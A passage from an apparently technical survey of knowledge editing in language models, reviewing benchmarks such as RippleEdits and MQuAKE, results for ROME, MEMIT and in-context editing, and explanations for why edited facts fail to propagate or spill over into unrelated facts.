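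Before scoring a model, Cohen and colleagues dropped every edit that had failed, meaning that the model didn't give the new answer when asked for it directly. They also dropped every test question that depended on a fact the model couldn't supply before the edit. For example, before testing whether an edit that changed someone's mother also changed their siblings, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children. This filter matters for interpreting the results, because a model with no information about Paisley Park Records cannot be expected to work out who its founder's siblings are. For GPT-2, the filter left only 29 per cent of the test questions about recent facts, compared with 71 per cent of those about popular subjects.

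### The results of RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND (a learned optimizer) on models of up to 20 billion parameters. The average score across the six tests ranged from 38 to 66 per cent, depending on the model, method and group of edits. These averages overstate how consistent the edits were, because some of the tests are easy. For example, accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. When MEMIT edited facts about popular subjects in GPT-2, the average was 49.6 per cent. The scores were 100 per cent for aliases and preservation, 45.2 and 21.2 per cent for the two kinds of composition, 24.3 per cent for relation specificity, and 6.7 per cent for logical generalization.

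The relation specificity score means that, after an edit to one fact about a popular person, GPT-2 got most of the other tested facts about that person wrong, although it had known them before. Such damage is not surprising, because ROME and MEMIT use a single key for everything the layer adds at the subject's name.

Popular subjects were especially hard on logical generalization, where ROME on GPT-J scored 5.5 per cent for popular subjects and 53.8 per cent for random ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more of the facts in a model relate to them. On GPT-2, MEND did better than ROME on logical generalization (39.1 against 26.5 per cent) but much worse on both kinds of composition. ROME did better on larger models.

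The best results came from in-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged and states the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". It beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The researchers could edit GPT-3 only in this way. Its average scores ranged from 77.7 to 90.3 per cent, but it got only about a third of the logical generalization questions right for recent and popular facts. It declined to answer 49 per cent of a sample of 100 such questions, compared with 28 per cent for LLaMA.

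### How the models fail

When an edited model gets a consequence wrong, one might expect it to give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues checked this by reading 200 failures for each of three models, once with ROME and once with in-context editing. They sorted the failures into old answers, abstentions (such as "unknown" or "a mystery"), and wrong or unrelated text. The figures are percentages of the failures:

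| Model | Method | Old answer | Abstention | Wrong or unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ROME | 27 | 31 | 42 |
| GPT-2 | In-context | 32 | 27 | 41 |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | In-context | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| LLaMA | ROME | 20.5 | 45 | 34.5 |
| LLaMA | In-context | 11 | 71 | 18 |

In every row, at least 68 per cent of the failures were abstentions or new errors. So when the model failed, the edit had usually changed its response without correcting it. The share may be somewhat lower for consequences alone, because Cohen and colleagues seem to have sampled from all six tests. In two of those tests the old answer is correct, so every failure is an abstention or a new error.

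In a word-processor document, by contrast, the outdated sentences would stay as they were. But the abstentions and new errors after a ROME edit are only weak evidence for storage holism, which predicts that the model stores the edited fact and its consequences in the same weights. In-context editing changes no weights, yet it produced an even higher share of abstentions and new errors on the two larger models. A model can therefore stop giving an old conclusion even when the weights that store it are unchanged.

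### Longer chains of facts

RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edited one. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark with chains of two to four steps. For instance, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has a new answer. To give it, the model has to combine the edited fact with an unedited fact about Sunak.

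Models with edited weights do badly on such questions. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared ROME, MEMIT and MEND on GPT-J and Vicuna-7B, using the part of MQuAKE in which the new facts are false. The edited models answered only 8 to 18 per cent of the questions correctly, even though each question came in three phrasings and one right answer was enough.

Zhao and colleagues also note that edited models generally do worse as the chains get longer. One possible reason is that a longer chain can contain more edited facts, so there are more edits that could fail.

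A model may reach the right final answer by a faulty route, so a right answer doesn't prove that it used the edited fact. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore proposed a stricter score, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is also right.

In-context editing does much better on these chains when the prompt also shows the model how to reason. Zhao and colleagues put five worked examples before the question, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning steps and the answer. With this prompt, GPT-J answered 81.7 per cent of the same questions correctly and Vicuna-7B answered 87.3 per cent. The "Imagine that" prompt alone was unreliable. GPT-J answered 67.2 per cent correctly with it, but Vicuna-7B answered only 20.6 per cent.

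Zhao and colleagues took their worked examples from MQuAKE, so the models' input included examples of the kind of reasoning the test required. The method also had no advantage on RippleEdits with GPT-J, where it scored 47.5 per cent and ROME scored 48.4. Still, the MQuAKE scores show that these models had most of the other facts in the chains and could combine them with a new one, although they mostly failed to do so when the new fact was in the weights.

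### Faults in the test data

MQuAKE became the standard test of long chains, but it contained many errors. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked the 3,000-case subset that most researchers use. The most common errors arise when researchers apply the edits from many cases to one model at once, because an edit from one case can change the right answer in another. For example, one case makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States, but the answer key for another assumes that he is still Indian. A model that uses the edited fact consistently will be marked wrong on the second case.

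When researchers apply all 3,000 cases together, such conflicts make the answer key wrong for 998 of them, or about a third. *DeepEdit* (2024) had already found and removed the same 998. Zhong and colleagues also report that up to 76 per cent of cases can be corrupted, but this figure comes from a second part of MQuAKE, built on real changes in the world. It applies when researchers edit 100 cases and then test the model on the unedited ones too. The original study and most later ones tested only the edited cases.

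When researchers edit the model for one case at a time, none of these conflicts affects the edited case, but weight editing still does badly. Zhao and colleagues list MEMIT's accuracy on GPT-J as 12.3 per cent with one case at a time, 9.8 with 100 edited together, 8.1 with 1,000 and 1.8 with 3,000. Conflicting edits may explain part of this decline, but they don't explain why accuracy is low even with one case at a time.

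A different error affects single edits as well. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three phrasings of the question leave out a link in the chain. For example, one chain links the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer, and the employer to its religion, but the questions ask what religion Mohler follows. An edit that gives him a new employer should not change that answer, so a model that keeps the old answer is right but is marked wrong. This fault is serious, but it affects only 22 per cent of the cases. Even the best weight-editing score that Zhao and colleagues report leaves about 82 per cent of the questions wrong, so most of the failures must have another cause.

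Repairing the data raised the scores of strong methods most. Zhong and colleagues tested two systems that keep the edited facts in an external store and look them up when needed. With 1,000 cases edited, MeLLo, which was introduced with MQuAKE, scored 14.4 per cent on the original data and 14.6 per cent on the repaired data. The score of GWalk, Zhong and colleagues' own system, rose from 36.1 to 57.4 per cent.

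### Scoring that flatters edits

Other faults in the tests make edited models look more consistent than they are. *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answers to 31.9 per cent of the propagation questions in RippleEdits appear word for word in the edited fact. In the Prince example, a model that repeats "Nicholas Carminowe" in answer to any question about siblings will pass the alias test and the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records. Cohen and colleagues also let each model write up to 20 tokens and marked the answer correct if the right name appeared anywhere in them.

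Copying is even easier with in-context editing, since the new fact is in the prompt. But copying cannot explain all of that method's success. The edit usually doesn't contain the answer to a question about the profession of Prince's siblings, yet GPT-3 scored between 83.3 and 100 per cent on questions of that type.

RippleEdits filters out failed edits, so it scores each method on a different set of cases, and a method that succeeds only with easy edits may look good. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 edits in each of several conditions, and between 18 and 99 passed the filter. The paper warns against comparing the scores directly. The same caution applies to the 29-point lead of in-context editing on LLaMA, although the lead is large and the MQuAKE results are consistent with it.

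Scores for the edited facts can also be inflated, which makes the gap between them and the scores for the facts' consequences look wider than it is. Yang and colleagues found that realistic scoring lowers success on older datasets as well as on their own. On CounterFact, average success across several methods and models fell from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success was about 10 per cent. So in some studies a model may miss the consequences because the edit never properly worked. RippleEdits largely avoids this problem, because Cohen and colleagues count a model's other answers only if it first produces the new answer itself.

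### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer editing methods are better at keeping old facts intact, but many consequences still don't follow. *SUIT* (2025), which presents an editing method of the same name, includes a test on 100 popular subjects from RippleEdits:

| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Compositionality I | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
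| Compositionality II | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Preservation | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

AlphaEdit and SUIT handle aliases perfectly but fail every question that describes the subject without naming it, such as one about "the founder of Paisley Park Records." The filter may have left only a small number of these cases.

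In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and Hamada M. (2026) extracted the logical rules relevant to each edit from a database of facts and turned them into multi-hop questions. With ROME and finetuning, accuracy was up to 24 per cent lower on the consequences than on the edited facts. The low scores on MQuAKE suggest a wider gap there, so its size probably depends a good deal on which consequences researchers choose to test.

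In June 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both sides of the ripple effect on GPT-J. They divided the facts around each edit into those that should change and those that should stay. They then calculated the percentage of required changes that the model made, and the percentage of facts that should have stayed but went from right to wrong:

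| Method | Required changes made | Facts wrongly disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.47 | 65.92 |
| MEMIT | 58.17 | 65.85 |
| PMET | 58.93 | 66.28 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.83 | 71.19 |
| GLAME | 68.23 | 54.46 |
| Average | 62.53 | 64.74 |

On average, the edited models made 62.53 per cent of the changes they should have made and lost 64.74 per cent of the facts they should have kept. AlphaEdit disturbed the most facts, although Fang and colleagues designed it to protect them. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, did best on both measures, so a method can make more of the required changes without damaging more of the other facts.

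The 62.53 per cent may include changes that were inserted directly, so it is not a reliable measure of how often GPT-J worked out consequences for itself. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues gave every editing method a set of neighbouring facts along with the requested edit, and the older methods inserted these facts as a batch. ROME on GPT-J then scored 52.6 per cent on logical generalization for popular subjects, compared with the 5.5 per cent Cohen and colleagues had found with the same model, method and group of subjects. The two studies differ in other ways, but directly inserting related facts is a likely reason for much of the improvement. If Huang and colleagues used the same procedure for the two averages, some of the required changes were inserted directly, and the additional edits may also have caused some of the disturbance.

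Huang and colleagues propose a method that uses logical rules to generate the facts that should change, collects others that should stay the same, and plans the weight change for all of them together. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, it scored 72.1 per cent on logical generalization and 72.4 on relation specificity, compared with 60.5 and 55.7 for AlphaEdit. The edited model is more consistent, which is what a user would want. But because a procedure outside the model worked out what follows from the new fact, the logical generalization score is weak evidence of whether the model can draw the conclusion from what it stores.

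## Why do the consequences so often fail to follow?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for these failures. An edit may change layers that the model does not use to work out the consequence. The edited fact and its consequence may depend on different weights. Or the edit may cover up the old fact without removing it. In all three explanations, the edit is at least partly responsible, but models also often fail to combine unedited facts.

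### The order of the layers

Answering a two-hop question requires chaining two facts. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon, who links the two facts, the bridge entity.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how six open models answer such questions without writing out any steps. They copied the running vector from one layer and position into a separate prompt that made the model describe the entity the vector represented. If the model then wrote "John Lennon", the vector already carried the result of the first step. They left out questions that a model could answer from a fragment such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because these may need no reasoning.

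When a model answered correctly, the bridge entity usually appeared early, at the last token of the song's name, and the answer appeared later, at the end of the prompt. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9. The method found the bridge entity at the song's name in only 49 per cent of these cases, so the model may sometimes have reached the answer another way.

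*MicroLens* (2026) describes a similar sequence in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. When the model was given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Texas was readable from its vector at "Dallas" from layer 6. Texas reached the last token at layer 23, and Austin appeared there three layers later. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento", so the model was using the state to find the capital. For questions about countries, the capital was readable as early as the country, as expected if the model had memorized the answer.

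This sequence is a problem for methods that edit early layers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, give the example of an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain. When a prompt names Spain, the edited layers receive the key for Spain and return the new value. But the prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" never mentions Spain. The model identifies the country only after the running vector has passed the edited layers. If later layers hold their own copy of the old fact, the model will answer "Madrid".

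In GPT-J, they found that information about the unnamed country peaked at the last token in layers 15 to 17, and information about the answer in layers 21 to 24. Removing the country from the middle layers made the right answer less probable, while removing an unrelated word had almost no effect. They then edited facts with PMET, a locate-and-edit method similar to MEMIT, and compared two-hop questions that needed the edited fact first with questions that needed it second. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the first row shows how the unedited model did with the original facts:

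| Model | Fact needed first | Fact needed second |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| After PMET | 64.3 | 2.9 |

The fact's position made little difference before the edit but a very large one afterwards. This is the best evidence that layer order matters, because a general inability to reason would have hurt performance on both kinds of question.

If the explanation is right, edits to late layers should have the opposite weakness, and *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do. ROME did worse when the edited fact came second, while WISE, which changes later layers, did worse when that fact came first.

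Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found the same division when they taught a model new facts by ordinary finetuning. They taught OLMo-7b some facts that it would need first. For example, it learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and they then asked what language people in John Doe's city speak. It would need other facts second. After learning that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, it had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. During training, they froze either the first 24 layers or the last 8, so that the new facts had to go elsewhere. The table gives the average rank of the right answer to the two-hop question, where 0 is best:

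| Frozen layers | New fact needed first | New fact needed second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no learning) | 9.3 | 9.5 |

In the first three rows, the model had learned the new facts themselves perfectly. So finetuning can store a fact in both early and late layers, and the model can draw different consequences from each copy. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which transplanted selected weights from a finetuned model into the original one, also found that models recall a new fact by two routes, one through the tokens of the entity's name and one through the final token, and sometimes need both.

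A language model may store the same fact in more than one place, so an editor who wants to change Spain's capital in the model may have to change several copies. Each copy can still be separate from other facts, so this redundancy is not storage holism.

Besides depth, the prompt used to fit the edit also matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues designed a method that follows the usual edit with a second one in deeper layers, fitted to a two-hop prompt. On a sample of MQuAKE questions, it raised accuracy from 15.9 to 28.4 per cent. Fitting the second edit to an ordinary one-step prompt gave only 17.7 per cent, and fitting it to the two-hop prompt but in early layers gave 15.1. It seems that the new value must be stored both in a deeper layer and under the key the model produces when it infers Spain, which may differ from the key it produces when it reads the word.

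Layer order also cannot explain why edits fail when the edited fact comes first in the reasoning. Yao and colleagues changed the citizenship of the baseball player Eddie Mathews from American to British and asked for the capital of his country. The model edited with MEMIT answered "Moscow", and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered "Birmingham". Both methods change early layers, where an edit should work for this question. A model trained with the researchers' own method answered "London", and its signal for the United Kingdom at the end of the prompt was stronger than in the other two models.

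An edit may also fail to change the parts of the network that use a fact in further reasoning. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared the circuits that GPT-2 Large uses for a one-step question about the company Crytek and for a two-step question that reaches Crytek through its game *Crysis 2*. The two-step question involved additional components in the middle and late layers. They argue that edits need to adapt such components too. But they compared only one example, and if the components already work for other facts, it isn't clear why a new fact would require changing them.

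### Overlapping gradients

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used gradients to try to predict which consequences will follow. The gradient of an answer's probability gives, for each weight in the model, the rate at which that probability would change if the weight increased slightly. Weights with large gradient values affect the answer most, so the researchers treated the gradient as a rough map of where the model stores the fact.

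Let *x* be the edited fact, such as Leonardo DiCaprio's American citizenship, and *y* a related fact, such as his speaking English. If *q* is the question and *a* the original answer, then

*g*ₓ = ∇*P*(*a*ₓ | *q*ₓ), *g*ᵧ = ∇*P*(*a*ᵧ | *q*ᵧ), and GradSim(*x*, *y*) = (*g*ₓ · *g*ᵧ) / (‖*g*ₓ‖ ‖*g*ᵧ‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.

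A short calculation shows why GradSim might predict ripple effects. Suppose we move the weights a small distance ε along −*g*ₓ, which makes "United States" less probable. The probability of "English" then changes by about

−ε *g*ₓ · *g*ᵧ = −ε ‖*g*ₓ‖ ‖*g*ᵧ‖ GradSim(*x*, *y*).

If GradSim is positive, "English" becomes less probable too. But we can't infer from this that "Arabic" will replace it after an edit that makes DiCaprio Syrian. The calculation also holds only for small steps along the gradient, and ROME and MEMIT calculate their changes differently.

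Qin and colleagues used RippleEdits to compare GradSim with the results of ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B. For facts that should change, the correlation between GradSim and success was as high as 0.85. But the data points formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each of them.

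Some of the errors make sense if edits spread through shared weights and not through logic. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original statement and its negation had very similar gradients. For questions about his language, models often output "Syria" again, and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In the bilingual model Baichuan, edits in one language rarely carried over to the other, and the similarity between the gradients for the two versions of a fact was close to zero.

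If this explanation is right, even a correct ripple effect may not involve inference. The model may output "Arabic" because the edit happened to move the right weights. However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's probability for facts that should stay the same. If shared weights were all that mattered, these facts should have changed with the edited one.

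Qin and colleagues stress that they have shown only a correlation. Layer order could partly explain it. If a two-hop question uses a copy of the fact in later layers, its gradient will fall largely on different weights from the direct question's, so GradSim will be low.

### Covering up the old answer

A ROME edit may override an old fact without removing it. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (March 2026) examined what successful edits do inside GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B. They estimated how much each layer's attention and MLP components individually added to the log-probability of the old and new answers, and compared the estimates from before and after the edit.

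Cao and colleagues found much the same pattern with ROME, MEMIT, finetuning and in-context editing. Attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP components together reduced support for the old one. They describe this reduction as suppression of the original fact, but we cannot tell from the pattern whether the fact is still stored. In-context editing produces the pattern without changing any weights, and a component would also stop supporting the old answer if an edit had erased the fact.

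They also tested the edits with two sets of prompts that cast doubt on the new fact. On 120 edits, ROME scored perfectly on the edited prompt in both models, but on the two sets of doubting prompts it scored 0.36 and 0.07 in GPT-2 XL, and 0.03 and 0.41 in LLaMA 2. This suggests that the new facts are fragile, but facts from ordinary training might also fail under such prompts. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the model did even worse, scoring between 0.00 and 0.06.

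The experiments on GPT-J give more direct evidence that old facts survive editing. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the unedited model gave the old answer to 44.3 per cent of MQuAKE questions that need the edited fact at the end of the chain. After editing with PMET, it still gave the old answer 41.9 per cent of the time, and the new answer only 6.5 per cent. When the edited fact came at the start of the chain, old answers fell from 38.4 to 23.6 per cent. So the edited model could still use the old fact, especially when it needed that fact late in the chain. A copy of the old fact may survive in layers that the edit did not change, which would make this another effect of layer order.

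Surviving old facts explain only some ripple failures. Most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues read were abstentions or new errors, which we would not expect from a hidden copy of the old fact.

### Facts that nobody edited

Before blaming an edit for a failure, we need to know how well the model draws consequences from facts it learned in training, which it often does badly. Yao and colleagues give the example of a model that can state Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship and the capital of Russia, but cannot complete "the capital of the country of citizenship of Fyodor Dostoyevsky is".

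Biran and colleagues studied hundreds of such failures and found that many are related to the order of the layers. They took the running vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there, so that it could use the intervening layers again. In 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and position, the model then answered correctly for at least one pair of layers. This shows that these models often had the information but could not retrieve it in the layers that remained. The figures do not describe a practical remedy, because the researchers tried many pairs and counted any success.

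Questions about real people and places can also make models look better at reasoning than they are, because the full answer may be in the training text. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this by finetuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts in each pair appeared in separate documents, in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models the task. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

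The models recalled the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the right answers were no more probable than answers shuffled between questions. So models can completely fail to combine two stored facts even when no locate-and-edit method has been used.

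Balesni and colleagues had more success when only one of the facts was new. They taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was, for example, Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the facts it needed from its original training. It answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. This setup is closer to most editing tests, which also combine a new fact with old ones. The result also shows that models can combine stored facts without writing out the steps, since nobody had written down the answers to these questions.

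In the same study, Balesni and colleagues tested whether layer order was the problem by teaching Llama 3 the first facts using only its early layers and the second facts using only later ones. Accuracy stayed near zero, which suggests that order isn't the whole problem. They also point out that if a model stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be about 50 per cent even without this control.

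They suspect that the model represents the bridge entity, Hay, differently in the two steps. After the first step, the vector for Hay is suited to outputting the word "Hay". To look up Hay's birthplace, the model needs a vector like the one it has when it reads "Hay". Writing the name out solves the problem, because the model then reads its own answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found support for this idea in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts and many two-hop questions, but kept 5 per cent of the facts out of those questions. The model learned to use these isolated facts as the first step of a new question, but never as the second. Its lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly. The second step failed because the upper layers had learned from single facts mainly to turn a finished answer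 into output, not to look anything up.

The researchers then made the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, so that the vector went through one set of layers twice. This forced the model to represent an inferred entity much as it represents one it reads, and the cosine similarity between the two representations rose from about zero to 0.81. The model had been near chance on questions whose second fact it had learned only in isolation. Its accuracy on these questions rose to 97 per cent when the first fact had appeared in two-hop training, and to 84 per cent when it had not. With sentences based on real data, the figures were 79 and 66 per cent. Nobody had edited this model, but it had failed in the same position where edits to GPT-J failed, and sharing the weights fixed the failure by making a fact available under the key that the model produces for itself.

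The latest work on ordinary pretraining suggests that the limitation persists in fairly large models. In November 2026, *Physics of Language Models* reported that models began to answer simple two-hop questions about birth years without written steps only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Even then, most of the advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The leading commercial models are much larger. Balesni and colleagues found that frontier models in 2024 also did better on real two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but that the gap might be shrinking with scale.

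Ordinary training can leave a fact even more isolated than this. In an earlier study with the same main title, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), unedited models learned to complete biographies with over 99 per cent accuracy. After further training on questions about half of the people, they could still answer almost no questions about the other half. They did much better when the original training text had described each person in several ways.

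*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) similarly distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model infer other facts, from "inert" facts, which it can only recall. The inferences in this study were statistical guesses rather than logical consequences. A fact was more likely to support such guesses if a linear function could easily extract it from the model's activations before fine-tuning, and this was a better predictor than the model's ability to recall the fact.

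Reversal failures also occur in models that haven't been edited. Balesni and colleagues note that researchers have found them in finetuned models and in models pretrained on natural text or large synthetic datasets. So an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but leaves the answer to the reverse question unchanged behaves much like an ordinary new fact.

A ripple failure is evidence about the edit only if unedited facts do better in the same role. In some models they do only slightly better. Yao and colleagues report that, before any edit, Llama 3 8B answered 79.0 per cent of the single steps in one part of MQuAKE but only 27.0 per cent of the full questions. After ROME edits, the figures were 86.8 and 17.6 per cent, so most of the gap between single steps and full questions existed before editing. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, accuracy on the full questions fell from 40.7 to 10.7 per cent.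 Editing also clearly harmed GPT-J, where accuracy collapsed only on questions that needed the edited fact as the second step.

Written reasoning also seems to help less with edited facts than with finetuned ones. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine two finetuned facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but not when they answered directly. For GPT-J edited with PMET, a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on MQuAKE only from 11.2 to 17.0 per cent. GPT-J is an older and weaker model, but it can answer most of these multi-step questions when the prompt contains the new facts and worked examples. So although ordinary facts also often fail to combine, a fact inserted by editing can remain hard to use even when the model can write out each step.

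## Does rewriting one fact leave unrelated facts alone?

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should not change where the Louvre is. If it does, the change is spillover. Edited models often lose other facts about the edited subject, as the specificity scores on RippleEdits showed. With ROME, such damage is easy to explain, because all facts about the tower share one key. Facts about other subjects have their own keys, so damage to them is better evidence of how a model stores facts. Some researchers call spillover a "ripple effect", but others use that name for the changes an edit should cause.

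### How stored facts interfere

ROME changes a layer's weights so that the key *k*∗ returns a new value *v*∗. The same change also affects what the layer returns for any other key *k*, by

*p* (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗), where *p* = (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k* / (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗.

The bracketed expression after the first *p* is the change the editor wants in the first fact's value. The other fact's value changes by *p* times that amount, so if *p* is 0, it stays the same.

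Suppose a layer has only two neurons and stores two facts, with keys *k*₁ = (1, 0) and *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8). These keys point in fairly similar directions. The matrix *C* = *k*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *k*₂*k*₂ᵀ has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), which gives *C*⁻¹*k*₁ = (1, −0.75). If we edit the first fact, the second one receives the share

*p* = (1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) / 1 = 0.

So the edit leaves the second fact untouched, even though the keys overlap.

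Now add a third fact with the key *k*₃ = (0, 1). The rows of *C* become (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), and *C*⁻¹*k*₁ becomes (0.82, −0.24). The same edit to the first fact now gives

*p* for the second fact = (0.82 × 0.6 − 0.24 × 0.8) / 0.82 ≈ 0.37

*p* for the third fact = −0.24 / 0.82 ≈ −0.29.

The second fact's value moves by about 37 per cent of the intended change, and the third's moves by about 29 per cent in the opposite direction. The third key is at right angles to the first, so we can't tell which facts an edit will disturb just by comparing their keys with the edited fact's key. The effect also depends on everything else the layer stores.

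With two facts, the editor could change the weights along a direction that the second key does not use. With three, the second and third keys together use every direction in the plane, so any change that affects the first fact must affect at least one of the others. ROME makes the total disturbance as small as possible, but no formula could eliminate it.

Some interference is also unavoidable in a larger layer if it stores more keys (*n*) than there are numbers in each key (*d*). For one edit, the squared shares received by all the other facts add up to 1/*h* − 1, where *h* = *k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗. The average of *h* over all the keys is *d*/*n*. In the example with three facts, *h* is 0.82 and the sum is 0.22.

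But in a large layer, each fact's share of the interference can be tiny. A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 numbers. If a layer stored ten times that many keys and spread the interference evenly, each of the other facts would typically receive about 0.8 per cent of the change. A change that small would rarely alter an answer, because the right word would usually remain the most probable. A single edit can therefore appear to leave other facts alone even in a model with thoroughly shared storage.

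### Superposition

This kind of crowding is called superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the share *p* and measured it between the keys of 128 subjects in eleven models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They found some interference in every layer of every model. Most shares were close to zero, but a few were large. Within each model family, larger models tended to have more shares close to zero, so spillover may be less of a problem in today's largest models.

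Some of the large shares are strange. In the first layer of GPT-J, *p* was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that changes one man's native language to French also changes the other's. It was also 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that the facts in such pairs are closely related. A simpler explanation is that the names end alike. The key comes from the last token of the name, and the first layer comes too early for the model to have combined that token much with earlier ones. Editing methods usually change later layers, where these pairs may be easier to separate.

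Keys can overlap in superposition even if each neuron has only one meaning, because a key is a pattern across thousands of neurons. For example, the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre might both use a neuron for Paris. So even if Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main function is right, it is not evidence that the model stores each fact separately.

### Facts that are close only inside the model

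If keys overlap, an edit may damage facts with no obvious connection to it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, 2024) looked for such damage in GPT-2 XL, using 30,319 fact triples from a public database. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. They compared two ways to decide which facts are close to an edit: whether the database links them, and whether the model represents them similarly.

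After 200 MEMIT edits to closely connected facts, the two measures of connection gave opposite results. Perplexity fell by 0.66 for facts directly linked to an edited fact in the database and rose by 2.61 for unconnected facts. When the researchers instead linked facts by their similarity inside the model, perplexity rose by 1.18 for direct neighbours and fell by 0.80 for unconnected facts. The edits therefore mostly harmed facts that the model represents similarly to the edited ones.

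This pattern did not hold for every method. After 200 ROME edits, perplexity rose by about 200 points or more at every distance on either measure, because the edits had ruined the whole model. Wang and colleagues report that even the best existing method seriously affected 16.51 per cent of unrelated facts, although a single edit significantly changed only a few. They reduced the damage by 54.75 per cent by retraining the model on the most affected facts.

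In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (March 2026) tried to predict spillover before making an edit. Their method, CLaRE, takes the running vector for each of two facts at the end of the subject's name, in the last of the layers thought to store facts, and calculates the cosine similarity between the two vectors. They collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects and chose 1,000 pairs for each of three models. In each pair, they edited one fact and measured how much the model's output for the other changed.

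The more similar the vectors were, the more the output changed. Across five editing methods, the rank correlation (which is 1 when two lists are in the same order) was between 0.70 and 0.92. For GradSim, the gradient measure that Qin and colleagues proposed, it was between 0.31 and 0.69. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same, but they used different pairs and a different measure of change. With CLaRE, outputs hardly changed when the similarity was below about 0.7, but the effects increased sharply above that.

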